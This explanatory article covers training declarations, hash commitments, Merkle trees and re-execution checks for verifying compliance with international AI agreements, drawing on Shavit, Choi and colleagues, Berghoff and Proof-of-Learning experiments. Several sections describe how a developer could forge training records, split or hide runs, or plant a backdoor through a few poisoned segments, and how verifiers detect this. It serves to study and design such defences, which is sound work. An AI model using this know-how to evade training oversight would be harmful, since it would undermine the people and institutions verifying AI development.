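# Training records kept during AI development, and who must prove compliance when they are missing

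## What a training declaration is and why the finished model is not enough

A training declaration is an AI developer's statement about a training run, made before or during the run to a party that will later check whether the run obeyed an agreed rule. The developer backs the statement with commitments, which are short published values that fix the contents of files without revealing them. The declaration rests on a training record, which consists of the settings, ordered data, intermediate copies of the model and logs that show how the model was made. The idea appears mainly in proposals for international agreements on AI, where governments that distrust each other would want evidence that the other side is not training something forbidden. Such an agreement can also include a harsher rule that treats a model without a matching record as a breach.

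### Training, weights and checkpoints

A modern AI model consists mainly of its weights, a list of numbers that can run to hundreds of billions or more. When someone types a question, a program combines the question with the weights in a long chain of multiplications and additions, and an answer comes out at the end. Nobody writes the weights by hand. Training usually starts from random values and changes them in small steps. At each step the program takes a batch of data, measures how far the model's output falls from the target, and calculates for every weight which way a small change would reduce the error. In its simplest form the step is

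w(t+1) = w(t) − η · g(w(t), b(t))

where w(t) stands for the weights after step t, b(t) for the batch of data at that step, g for the gradient (the direction in which the error grows fastest) and η for the learning rate, a setting that controls the size of the step. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, described the large runs of the time as thousands or millions of such updates, on hundreds or thousands of specialised chips, over weeks or months.

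Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals, if only so they can restart after a crash. Checkpoints and the ordered batches between them form the core of a training record (Shavit calls it a "transcript") because the equation relates each checkpoint to the next.

### What an agreement might restrict

Proposed limits most often apply to compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single multiplications. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) distinguishes limits on total FLOP from limits on speed, in FLOP per second. According to Shavit, a rule could also address the training data, for instance whether it contains code that exploits security holes. It could address the training method, such as the share of steps that used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts.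 It could also cap the finished model's scores on agreed tests, or combine several of these conditions.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose numerical limits of this kind in a draft treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a long halt to the most advanced development. Their draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and could use only techniques from an approved list. Post-training, which in the draft includes any further training of a model older than the agreement, would have a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP. For comparison, they estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

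### What the weights leave open

An inspector who has only the finished model can check some of these limits. The inspector can count the weights, and a test that finds a forbidden ability shows that the model breaks a rule about abilities. But most of the rules above concern how the model was trained, and the weights need not include any record of when training took place, what data it used or how many operations it took.

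More than one training run can produce the same final weights, because different starting points, data and settings can lead to the same result. If a model had a single weight with a final value of 5, for example, it could have started at 2 and moved up by 3, or started at 1 and moved up by 4. A real model has vastly more weights, and a history picked at random will not reproduce them all, but there is still no guarantee that only one history would. Shavit therefore wants a check to establish, with high probability, both that retraining from the record would give the weights in question and that no other valid record would have done so.

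A model's abilities are weaker evidence of its training compute than its weights are. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year as methods improve. At that rate, a level that took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in one year would take 10²⁴ a year later and about 3.3 × 10²³ the year after that. A tester who finds this level in an undated model cannot tell from the score whether the training run used three times the draft treaty's main ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP or a third of it.

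The separate ceiling for older models makes a model's training history matter even more. Under the draft, a run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP is lawful, with approval, if it started from fresh weights, but unlawful if it continued training a model from before the agreement, even though both runs could produce models of similar ability.

An inspector also cannot learn enough by looking inside the finished model. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* says that even developers find many properties of their own models difficult to verify directly, and that interpretability, the study of models' inner workings, is inadequate for reliably proving such properties to anyone else. Watching a data centre from outside does not help much either because, as Shavit points out, training for beneficial and criminal purposes requires the same hardware and differs at most in code and data.

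Part of the difficulty is common to all arms control. Harack, Trager and colleagues call it an asymmetric burden of proof in *Verification for International AI Governance*. A state can prove that it has an ability by demonstrating it, but may need a great deal of varied evidence to prove that it lacks one. Inspectors therefore base their checks on declared sites and activities, and search separately for what the declarations omit. Accounting helps when an important input is finite. If a state's known chips could have done 100 units of work in a year, and verified declarations cover 95, then those chips could have done at most 5 units of hidden work. Harack and colleagues concede that secret chips would make this calculation misleading.

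### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

A developer who first writes down a training history after a dispute has begun can tailor it to the accusation. Commitments made during the training run prevent this. They rely on a hash function, a standard cryptographic tool that turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, has 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) possible outputs. Different files with the same hash must exist, because there are more possible files than hashes, but in practice nobody can find them.

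To commit to a file, the developer publishes a hash of it and keeps the file. A sound commitment is binding, meaning the developer cannot later produce a different file with the same hash, and hiding, meaning the hash reveals nothing about the file's contents. A hash alone is more reliably binding than hiding. If the file contains only a learning rate, an outsider can hash every plausible rate and see which one matches. The usual remedy is to add a long random number to the file before hashing it, and to reveal that number only when the file is checked.

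A large training record may contain millions of files. A Merkle tree reduces them to one published value by hashing each file, then hashing the hashes in pairs until only one is left. Suppose a record has four files: the settings (A), a portion of the data (B), a checkpoint (C) and a log (D). To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose their hashes are 12, 45, 83 and 60. We can combine two hashes by adding three times the left one to seven times the right one and keeping the last two digits.

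- A with B: 3 × 12 + 7 × 45 = 351, which leaves 51.
- C with D: 3 × 83 + 7 × 60 = 669, which leaves 69.
- The two results together: 3 × 51 + 7 × 69 = 636, which leaves 36.

The developer publishes only the number 36. Months later, the inspector asks for checkpoint C. The developer hands over C, the fingerprint of D (60) and the combined fingerprint of A and B (51). The inspector computes C's fingerprint from the file, 83, and combines it with 60 to get 69. The inspector then combines 51 with 69 to get 36, which matches the published number. The developer does not have to show A, B or D. If the developer had substituted a checkpoint with the fingerprint 84, the two steps would have given 72 and then 57, and the check would have failed.

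The tree also fixes the order of the files, which matters for training data. If A and B are swapped, the first sum leaves 19 instead of 51. Anyone could defeat this toy version in minutes because it has only a hundred possible fingerprints, but the steps are the same with a real hash function. The method also scales well, since checking one file out of four takes two extra fingerprints and checking one out of a million takes about twenty.

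Researchers have built both devices into systems for training. In *OVIG*'s (2026) protocol, a provider trains a model to a public specification, then posts the top hash of a Merkle tree over its checkpoints, in order. *OVIG* explains that this stops the provider from swapping checkpoints after learning which parts of the run the auditors have picked. However, the hash binds the provider only once it is posted, after training has ended. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype that records hashes during training, so that a verifier can later compare them with the files. The prototype handles classification and regression on tables and images, tasks far removed from training the largest models.

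A developer can commit to a false log as easily as to an accurate one, and a matching hash shows only that the log has not changed since the commitment. More broadly, the UN Scientific Advisory Board says that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight. An inspector still has to test whether the committed files could have produced the model, chiefly by re-execution, which means repeating a stretch of training from one checkpoint to see whether it leads to the next.

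### The prover, the verifier and the covert adversary

Researchers on this subject call the party that must show compliance the prover and the party that checks it the verifier. Within a country, the prover might be a company and the verifier a regulator. Harack and colleagues note that between countries, a government may have to be both at once, showing its own compliance while checking everyone else's.

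Shavit assumes that the prover is a covert adversary, a term from cryptography that here means a party that may gain from breaking the rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. The verifier therefore needs only a high enough chance of catching a violation, not certainty. Suppose cheating brings a gain G if it goes unnoticed and a loss L if the verifier detects it, which happens with probability p. Cheating has a positive expected gain only if (1 − p)G is greater than pL, which means p is below G/(G + L). If the loss is nine times the gain, a detection chance above one in ten is enough to deter cheating, but if the gain is nine times the loss, the chance must be above nine in ten. A state that expects a decisive advantage from advanced AI could well be in the second position, so how reliable an agreement's checks must be depends on how much its members think they could gain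 by breaking it.

Training records offer little protection against a government that no longer tries to hide its violations. Scher and colleagues treat open violation as a separate problem and propose responding with diplomacy, sanctions and, if those fail, other measures to disrupt the project.

### Keeping records, declaring them, and presuming a violation

Proposals in this field involve three rules that are easy to confuse. A duty to keep records requires a developer to store them and produce them on request. A duty to declare requires the developer to notify the verifier of a training run and hand over commitments before or during the run. A presumption of violation is a rule of evidence that lets the verifier treat a model with no matching record as the product of forbidden training. If the presumption is rebuttable, the prover can overturn it by showing that the model was not the product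 of forbidden training.

Suppose an inspector finds a capable model on a company's servers, with no declaration and no files from its training. If the agreement only requires companies to declare training runs and keep the records, the company has committed a procedural violation. The inspector still has to prove a substantive violation, meaning that the company carried out training the agreement forbids. If the agreement also presumes that a run with missing records was unlawful, the company has to prove that the run was lawful. A company that declared its run on time and then lost the files in a fire would have met the duty to declare but not the duty to keep records, and the presumption would still apply unless the agreement made an exception for accidents.

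An agreement can have the first two rules without the third. For a domestic comparison, Shavit uses the financial transaction records that regulators require firms to keep. A regulator can punish a firm for missing records without concluding that the firm laundered money. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes an arrangement that computer scientists are discussing, in which developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and companies that rent out computing power would verify the notification before granting access. This would enforce a duty to declare without presuming anything about models that lack a record.

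The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does contain a presumption, but it concerns the developer's purpose. Article IV would require states to report any training run above 10²² FLOP before it begins, and to include the training code. Under Article II, the parties would assume that any unauthorised AI development that exceeds the limits aims to create superintelligence, meaning AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Because this presumption applies only to development that has broken the limits, an inspector who had found only a missing record could not rely on it.

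### The position in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no known international agreement requires developers to declare training runs to other governments or keep training records for them to check. Companies in the United States and China build most of the leading models. In September, the two countries set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to statements from both governments quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

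Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for closer coordination against the security risks of AI (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Trump spoke the same day against global rules that could constrain the technology (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That commitment concerns how AI systems are used, so a state could honour it without keeping any training checkpoints.

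Researchers from the United States and China are working on what a more demanding agreement would need. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examined how the two governments could turn shared goals into claims that each could check. They found that some of the available mechanisms are more mature than others, and that arrangements acceptable to both sides will take more research, testing and talks with the authorities and companies involved.

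## How a training record is committed and checked

*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020) describes how to commit to a whole training run with one Merkle tree. Berghoff, who worked at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, was concerned with data poisoning, in which an attacker slips crafted examples into the training data to manipulate the model.

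The leaves of the tree hold a description of the network, the training method with its settings and random seeds, a hash of each data item, the order in which the run used those items, and the starting weights. The developer digitally signs the top hash so nobody can replace it later. To check the run, a verifier confirms the signature, rebuilds the tree from the files, hashes the training data, and trains the network again from the same starting weights. If the result differs from the model being checked, the record is false.

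Retraining takes as much computing as the original run, and the developer has to hand over all the data. Berghoff therefore added a partial check, in which the tree also holds checkpoints. Each checkpoint has its step number, its weights and a list of the data used between it and the next one. The verifier picks some of the segments between checkpoints and repeats only those, so the developer discloses only the data for them.

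Berghoff's verifier starts with a model that the developer has presented. A government worried about secret training cannot rely on this, because the developer may never present the model that matters most. Shavit's 2023 design starts with the chips instead.

### From the chips to the record

In Shavit's notation, a training record is T = {M, D, W}, where M is the code, settings and random seed, D is the ordered batches of data, and W is the checkpoints saved every k steps (W₀, Wₖ, W₂ₖ and so on). Many training methods also keep running averages of past gradients, which the checkpoints must include for training to resume correctly.

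A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so developers split the weights into shards and put one on each chip. Shavit proposes that the chip's firmware, its built-in control software, should occasionally pause the chip, copy its shard to the developer's own storage, and record a hash of the copy. The hash either stays in memory that only the firmware can write to or goes to a server that the verifier trusts. The pauses have to come at random moments, because a developer who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just before each one.

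Months later, an inspector reads a hash from a chip. The developer must produce the shard that matches it and a training record that accounts for that shard. The verifier trains forward from the last checkpoint before the snapshot, using the recorded batches, and checks whether the matching slice of the weights agrees with the shard. If it does, the verifier knows which run the chip was working on and can compare that run's data, settings and compute with the agreement. Developers would need records of small runs as well as large ones, because a shard with no record could have come from either.

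The weights from re-execution rarely match exactly. Computers round their results, so on most machines (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) give slightly different answers, and chips working in parallel do not always add numbers in the same order. These differences grow as training continues. The verifier therefore cannot compare the two sets of weights by their hashes, and measures the distance between them instead:

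‖W(i+k) − W′(i+k)‖ < ε

Here W(i+k) is the recorded checkpoint, W′(i+k) is the result of re-execution from the checkpoint k steps earlier, and ε is the tolerance.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) divides the distance between the re-executed weights and the recorded checkpoint by how far the weights moved during the segment. If the weights moved 10 units and re-execution ends 0.02 units from the checkpoint, the error is 0.2 per cent. An error of 3 units, or 30 per cent, would need explaining. The tolerance has to be wide enough to accept honest records without leaving room to hide extra data. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) sets the tolerance by re-executing segments of the verifier's own run and allowing a margin above the largest error found.

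### What would count as proof

Passing this check means little if a developer can cheaply build a false record that also passes. Shavit therefore defined a standard called Proof-of-Training-Transcript. A scheme consists of a pair (R, V), where R is the procedure that the developer follows in training and reporting, and V is the verifier's procedure. Suppose a run that follows R produces the weights Wₜ and the true record T. The verifier should nearly always accept that record:

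Pr[V(T, Wₜ) = accept] > 1 − δ₁, with δ₁ small.

A spoof is a record T′ = {M′, D′, W′} that differs substantially from the true one in its data, its settings or both:

d₁(D, D′) ≥ δ₃ and/or d₂(M, M′) ≥ δ₄

where d₁ counts the data items added or removed and d₂ measures how far apart the settings are. The scheme is J-efficient if V takes at most J time. It is F-hard if no algorithm A that runs in less than F time can turn the true record into a spoof for which

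Pr[V(A(T), Wₜ) = accept] > 1 − δ₂.

J is the most compute that checking can take, and F is the least that a reliable forgery can take. If a run took a million chip-hours, a scheme with J at 10,000 chip-hours and F at five million would let the verifier check the record with 1 per cent of the compute used for training, while a forger would need five times that used for training. δ₂ determines how often a forgery must pass to count as reliable, and a useful scheme needs a large δ₂. At 0.9, no forgery that takes less compute than F can pass more than one time in ten, but at 0.01, such a forgery could pass nine times in ten and the scheme would still meet the definition.

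Shavit started from Proof-of-Learning, a method that Hengrui Jia and colleagues published in 2021 for settling who trained a model. It guards against a thief who has the final weights but not the original record, and who gains nothing by spending more than honest training would cost. The forger in Shavit's problem is harder to stop, having carried out the training and kept the true record, which can be altered piece by piece. This forger may also be willing to pay double the cost of honest training to hide a forbidden run.

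### Why the developer should commit first

Suppose a developer has finished a forbidden training run and wants to attribute the final weights to harmless data. If the model had a single weight that had to move from 2 to 5 in one step, the developer would only need data that produces a gradient of −3/η, where η is the learning rate. Choi and colleagues describe published attacks that apply this idea to real networks by adding chosen noise to the data or reordering it. The developer can also choose starting weights already close to the desired end point.

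These tricks require the forger to know where the weights are or where they must end up. Shavit proposes that the developer commit to M and D at the start and that the chip's firmware log the hash, to prove that the commitment came before any later snapshot. At that point the developer does not know what path the weights will take or when the chip will save them, so it cannot choose false data to fit the snapshot. A developer who commits to harmless data and then trains on something else ends up with weights that the committed data do not reproduce.

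Shavit would also require developers to generate starting weights from a public random-number generator and a short seed. A developer could then not claim that a snapshot taken during training was the random starting point of a run that had not begun. The rule would also prevent developers from splitting one run into several. Without it, a developer facing a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP per run could report a run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP as four runs of 7.5 × 10²³, each starting from the final weights of the one before.

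Choi and colleagues go further and derive the seed from the data:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ s_rand)

The developer computes the seed for a training run by hashing the data items together with a number the developer chooses. Changing that number lets an honest developer repeat an experiment with a different seed. The seed fixes both the starting weights and the order of the data. If a forger changes one character of one document to steer the run, the seed changes, and the run starts from different weights with the data in a different order.

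The developer also has to commit without knowing which tests the verifier will use. Shavit suggests that verifiers could keep some tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with some of its methods for inspecting nuclear sites.

### Data that arise during the run

In reinforcement learning, a developer cannot commit to all the data at the start, because the data come from the model's own attempts, so the data at step 10,000 depend on the weights at step 9,999. Shavit saw no obvious way to extend the early commitment to this case. Choi and colleagues offer a partial answer for data that arrive in large blocks. The developer derives a new seed from each block before training on it, and each block must be large enough that the developer cannot search through the possible orderings for a convenient one. Choi and colleagues say their protocol does not apply to reinforcement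 learning.

A developer can still make rolling commitments, a chain in which each new hash covers both the previous hash and the latest data. The toy rule used earlier for Merkle trees (three times the left number plus seven times the right, keeping the last two digits) also works for a chain. If the opening commitment is 36 and the first block of attempts has the fingerprint 20, the next commitment is 3 × 36 + 7 × 20 = 248, which leaves 48. A second block with the fingerprint 75 gives 3 × 48 + 7 × 75 = 669, which leaves 69. If the developer alters the first block so that its fingerprint becomes 21, the two commitments become 55 and 90, and the last no longer matches the published 69.

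Designs differ in how often a record is added to the chain. Nguyen and colleagues propose one Merkle root per epoch (one full pass through the data). The verifier then draws the segments to check from that epoch, and the developer can delete the other checkpoints. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) add a record at every update.

Rolling commitments protect less than a full commitment at the start, because the developer knows the current weights when choosing the next block of data. A developer that had already trained a forbidden model elsewhere could try to pick blocks that steer the declared run towards it. One possible defence is to check where the data came from. In reinforcement learning, the model's attempts are outputs of recorded weights, so a verifier with the right random seeds could regenerate a sample of them. That would not work for rewards from human raters, who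 may not give the same score twice. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) still listed reinforcement learning among the open problems for its own design.

### How many segments to check

Suppose 5 per cent of the segments in a record are false and the verifier re-executes 45 of them, chosen at random. Each choice has a 95 per cent chance of landing on a genuine segment. The chance that all 45 do so is 0.95⁴⁵, or about 10 per cent, so the verifier finds at least one false segment about 90 per cent of the time. In general, if a share q of the segments is false, finding at least one with probability p takes

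n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

checks. The length of the run does not appear in the formula. Forty-five checks cover 4.5 per cent of a record with 1,000 segments but only 0.045 per cent of one with 100,000, so for segments of a given length, checking becomes cheaper relative to training as runs grow.

Small falsifications are much harder to find. If 1 per cent of the segments are false, the verifier needs 230 checks for the same 90 per cent chance of finding one. Berghoff gives an example of a record with 2,500 segments, five of them false. A verifier who checks 50 segments at random will miss all five about 90 per cent of the time. Five segments might be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. Random checks are therefore better at catching violations that run through much of the training than at catching a few poisoned documents.

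The formula can also mislead about compute because it counts segments rather than work. Berghoff points out that a developer can lie about how many steps a segment contains. If a record had 1,000 segments with equal declared step counts, but ten contained 100 times the declared number, the run would have used almost twice the declared compute. Yet 45 random checks would have only a 36 per cent chance of hitting at least one of those ten segments. Shavit's chip logs would help because they take snapshots of the weights at random moments. About half of the snapshots would fall inside the ten inflated segments, and re-executing the declared steps would be unlikely to reproduce the captured weights.

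Nguyen and colleagues suggest drawing the segments with a number that does not exist before the developer commits, such as the hash of the next block on a public ledger, so that the developer cannot predict which ones will be checked. They acknowledge that if the verifier announces a fixed number of draws as training proceeds, the developer knows after the last one that the rest of the run will go unchecked. They therefore propose checking each segment independently with a small probability, so that the developer cannot predict later draws from earlier ones. The verifier should also confirm that each segment ends where the next begins and that the last one ends at the finished model. Otherwise, a developer could commit to segments from one run and submit the model from another.

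### How many chips to inspect

Similar arithmetic applies to chip inspections. A chip is useful evidence only if it took part in the forbidden run and also saved a snapshot of it. Shavit multiplies the two probabilities to find s, the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / (a·T·C)) · (1 − e^(−f·Tₘ)))] · (Tₘ / T)

- H is the size of the run in FLOP, and a is the FLOP that one chip can do in a day.
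- C is the number of chips the owner has.
- T is the length of the run and Tₘ the length of a monitoring period, both in days.
- f is the average number of snapshots per chip per day.
- p is the desired chance of detection, which Shavit sets at 90 per cent.

One row of Shavit's table concerns a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the projected requirement for a model with a trillion weights, by an owner with 100,000 chips. The example uses Nvidia's H100, which can do 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day. A run lasting a year would need at least 4,027 of them, or about 4 per cent of the owner's stock. With one snapshot every ten days on average, a chip has a 95 per cent chance of saving at least one in a 30-day period. A randomly chosen chip therefore holds evidence with probability 0.0403 × 0.95, or about 3.8 per cent. Reaching a 90 per cent chance of detection takes about 59 inspections over the year, or roughly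 five a month. Shavit's table rounds this up to 60. (The table's caption gives T as 30 days, but the figure of 60 follows only if the run lasts 365 days and the monitoring period is 30.)

Larger chip stocks and smaller training runs both require more inspections. An owner with ten million chips would face about 6,000 inspections a year for the same run. Finding a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, among 100,000 chips would take about 24,300 inspections, equal to nearly a quarter of the stock. Shavit also estimated that, if each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, monitoring ten million faster chips worldwide for runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 at the IAEA in 2021.

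An owner gains little by using fewer chips for longer, because inspectors then have more opportunities to find them. Shavit calculated that doing so lowers the chance of detection by less than 5 per cent. A more important limitation is that the guarantee covers only runs of at least 2H. A snapshot from the first H operations does not prove a violation, since the owner could have stopped before reaching the limit. To be confident of catching every run above 10²⁴ FLOP, the verifier would have to set H at half that and inspect about twice as many chips.

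### Accurate declarations and complete ones

The formula works only if C is correct, and no training record can establish how many chips an owner has. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking what a developer has declared from finding what the declaration leaves out.

For declared work, the verifier has to establish that the developer did what the declaration describes and that the work complied with the rules. An accurate declaration can still reveal a violation, for example if it lists data that the agreement bans. The verifier also has to rule out undeclared work, both on chips it knows about and in hidden data centres.

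Because a developer can commit to a false record, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues add an independent witness on the network between the machines. Without one, they warn, the commitments could be consistent with each other and still describe computation that never took place. Re-execution provides evidence that the record is accurate, but it does not show that the data are acceptable. Berghoff notes that someone still has to examine the data for poisoning, because the hash tree shows only which data the run used.

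Verifying that a company has declared all of its training requires evidence beyond the records of the runs it declares. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and declares a run on 60,000 of them. Every segment that the verifier picks could re-execute correctly even if the other 40,000 chips had spent the year training a second model.

If inspectors know about those 40,000 chips, they can read the chips' logs and ask for a training record that matches each snapshot. They could also compare the declared work with the data centre's power use, or hash all the data entering and leaving the cluster, as *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes. If the chips are in an undeclared building, the verifier has to find them by tracking chips from the factory, or through whistleblowers and intelligence services.

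Logging can have gaps even in known data centres. The same chips can train an AI model or run a climate simulation, and Shavit had no straightforward way to distinguish the two in firmware. Until someone finds one, some chips would have to be exempt from logging, and the system's guarantee would cover only the rest.

Baker and colleagues conclude that a verification system is roughly as strong as its weakest part. If re-execution catches 90 per cent of false records but searches find only 20 per cent of hidden data centres, a rational cheat will build a hidden data centre, and checking more segments of the declared runs would not change that.

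### Progress on Shavit's open problems

Shavit presented the design as a set of problems for others to solve. The largest was finding a scheme that meets the definition of Proof-of-Training-Transcript. Later in 2023, Choi and colleagues, including Shavit, wrote that the original paper "defines, but does not solve" this problem. Their seed method makes false records harder to construct, and their tests can flag suspicious segments without retraining, but they do not claim that these methods are provably secure. No result described here establishes a value of F for training a large model, so a verifier cannot yet say how much work a convincing forgery would take.

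There has been more progress on reducing the overhead of checking. Liu and Sharma reduce the weights to a short fingerprint at every update and replay a random selection of updates. In their tests on models with up to two billion weights, this lengthened training by at most 19%. But their practical version assumes that the developer cannot copy or alter a protected program running on the developer's own machines. That may be reasonable for a research leaderboard, which is one of the uses they propose, but a government with skilled hackers might well break the protection.

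Zero-knowledge proofs show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Shavit rejected them as too slow for large training runs, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that the slowness comes from how earlier systems were designed. They propose a faster architecture, which nobody has yet built in full.

Secure logging on the chip remains difficult. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rated its feasibility as medium and estimated it was one to five years away. Baker and colleagues are more cautious about chip security in general, noting that individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken leading companies' security features. Shavit anticipated that owners with unlimited physical access could defeat a chip's protections, and relied on inspectors to find the damage that most such attacks leave. Baker and colleagues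 suggest monitoring with separate devices outside the chip, which both sides could examine and inspectors could add to chips already in use.

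## What experiments show about detecting false training records

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) presents the ownership test that Shavit started from. The test is also meant for firms that need to check training they have spread across strangers' computers. The verifier re-runs the training segments where the weights changed most, on the theory that a forger's shortcuts are easiest to spot there.

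### Measuring reproduction error

Jia and colleagues needed a scale for judging how far re-execution misses the recorded checkpoint. They trained two models of the same design on the same data, but with different starting weights and a different data order, and measured how far apart the finished weights were. They then expressed reproduction error as a share of this reference distance:

error = ‖W(t+k) − W′(t+k)‖ / d_ref

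Here W(t+k) is the recorded checkpoint, W′(t+k) is the result of re-executing k steps, and d_ref is the reference distance. An error near 1 means that the re-executed result is no closer to the recorded checkpoint than an unrelated model would be.

The tests used two image classifiers, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, each trained on 50,000 small images for about 78,000 steps. An error of 1 would mean that the original and repeated results were as far apart as two unrelated models. For ResNet-20, re-executing single steps gave an error of about 0.001, while repeating the whole run with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order gave about 0.95. On ordinary hardware, Berghoff's full retraining check could therefore reject an honest developer.

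Software settings that force repeatable arithmetic reduced the full-run error for ResNet-20 to about 0.57. They also slowed training, lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point, and did not help ResNet-50. Saving a checkpoint about once per epoch, as many developers already did, worked better for ResNet-20 without slowing training.

False records have passed early checking schemes, including the original Proof-of-Learning. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists two unsolved tasks: making such proofs robust against forgers and making them practical for very large training runs.

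### Uniqueness and faithfulness

Choi and colleagues designed their tests to catch the published forgeries and, like Shavit, wanted to stop even those that cost more than honest training. This led them to two requirements:

- **Uniqueness:** the developer cannot find a second dataset that would honestly have produced the same final weights.
- **Faithfulness:** the verifier can detect checkpoints that training on the declared data could not have produced.

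Choi and colleagues' main tool for uniqueness is a seed computed from the data, which determines the starting weights. It works only if different starting weights lead to different final weights. In a simple linear model they may not, because every starting point can lead to the same answer. A large network has many equivalent answers, because swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, leaves its behaviour unchanged. Ten units can be arranged in 3,628,800 ways. Choi and colleagues argue that a random start is very unlikely to end at one particular arrangement, so a forger cannot find a suitable seed by trial and error. They present this as an informal argument, and it assumes that the equivalent answers lie far apart, which is not true of every network.

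### Testing what a model has just learned

Most of the experiments concern faithfulness. Choi and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 language model, which has 124 million weights, on about 8.8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which divided the run into 18 segments. They also examined published checkpoints of three Pythia models, with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights. Pythia was suitable because its developers had released the exact order of the training data.

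The tests rely on the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts a piece of text. For a document d and a checkpoint W, Choi and colleagues define memorization as

M(d, W) = (average loss on unseen documents) − (loss on d)

and the jump in memorization over segment i as

Δ(d, i) = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁).

Suppose the average loss on unseen documents is 3.20 at both ends of a segment. If the loss on one document falls from 3.18 to 3.05, its memorization rises from 0.02 to 0.15, a jump of 0.13. Similar jumps across many documents suggest that the model trained on them during the segment.

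On average, memorization of a segment's data was highest at the checkpoint saved right after that segment, and then faded. The pattern disappeared when Choi and colleagues compared the checkpoints with a false data order, and it persisted when they trained GPT-2 on the same data twice. It was clearer in larger models. Near the end of training, when each step changes the weights less, the pattern was still visible in the 1-billion-weight Pythia model, but in the 70-million-weight model the memorization scores for trained and unseen documents largely overlapped.

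Other research supports part of this finding. According to *Position* (2026), an early experiment on Pythia found no link between when a text appeared in training and how well the model memorized it, but later studies with better methods found that models memorize data from later in training more. The review also cautions that researchers still have basic gaps in their understanding of how memorization develops.

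A verifier can use the pattern to check the declared data order. Half of all training documents have a jump above the median, so if the declared order is false, about half of the documents sampled from a segment should be above it too. The probability that 70 or more out of 100 would be above it by chance is then about 1 in 25,000.

### Detecting omitted data

A developer might claim to have trained on data it skipped, either to exaggerate its work or to make room for undeclared data. To test for this, the verifier picks a cut-off so that a known share of unseen documents have jumps below it. Documents the model has just trained on should have jumps below the cut-off much less often.

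Let κ be the share of the claimed data that the developer skipped. If skipped documents behave like other unseen documents, then

f_claimed = (1 − κ) · f_trained + κ · f_unseen ≥ κ · f_unseen

where each f is the share of that group below the cut-off. Dividing by f_unseen gives

κ ≤ f_claimed / f_unseen.

If 10 per cent of unseen documents fall below a cut-off, but only 3 per cent of the documents a developer claims to have trained on do, the developer skipped at most about 30 per cent of the claimed documents (0.03/0.10). Had it skipped 40 per cent, those alone would have put 4 per cent of the claimed documents below the cut-off. The true share could be much lower, because some documents the model did train on also fall below the cut-off. If 1 per cent of the trained documents do, the developer skipped about 22 per cent, and if 3 per cent do, it skipped none.

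Choi and colleagues removed 0, 5, 50 or 95 per cent of the data from GPT-2 training segments and applied the test to 1 per cent of the documents, with 20 random seeds. The test's upper bound on the share of missing data was low for honest segments and consistently separated them from altered ones, even when only 5 per cent was missing. The test also worked for the two larger Pythia models. With 5,000 steps between checkpoints, however, the bound for honest segments of the 1-billion-weight model was about 5 per cent, so the verifier could not rule out that one document in twenty was missing.

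The test failed on the Pythia model with 70 million weights, where even honestly reported segments had a high bound. A high bound therefore justifies re-executing a segment but does not prove that the developer omitted anything.

### Detecting added data

Memorization tests do little to detect undeclared data, because the verifier does not know which documents to test. Choi and colleagues showed this by adding either 50 per cent more web text or 5 per cent computer code to one segment of GPT-2's training. Memorization of the declared documents looked normal, but the weights had moved unusually far during the segment. Re-executing the segment with only the declared data also produced a checkpoint that differed from the recorded one by more than repeated honest runs differed from each other. Re-execution also detected an addition of about 3 per cent to one segment of the smallest Pythia model's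 training.

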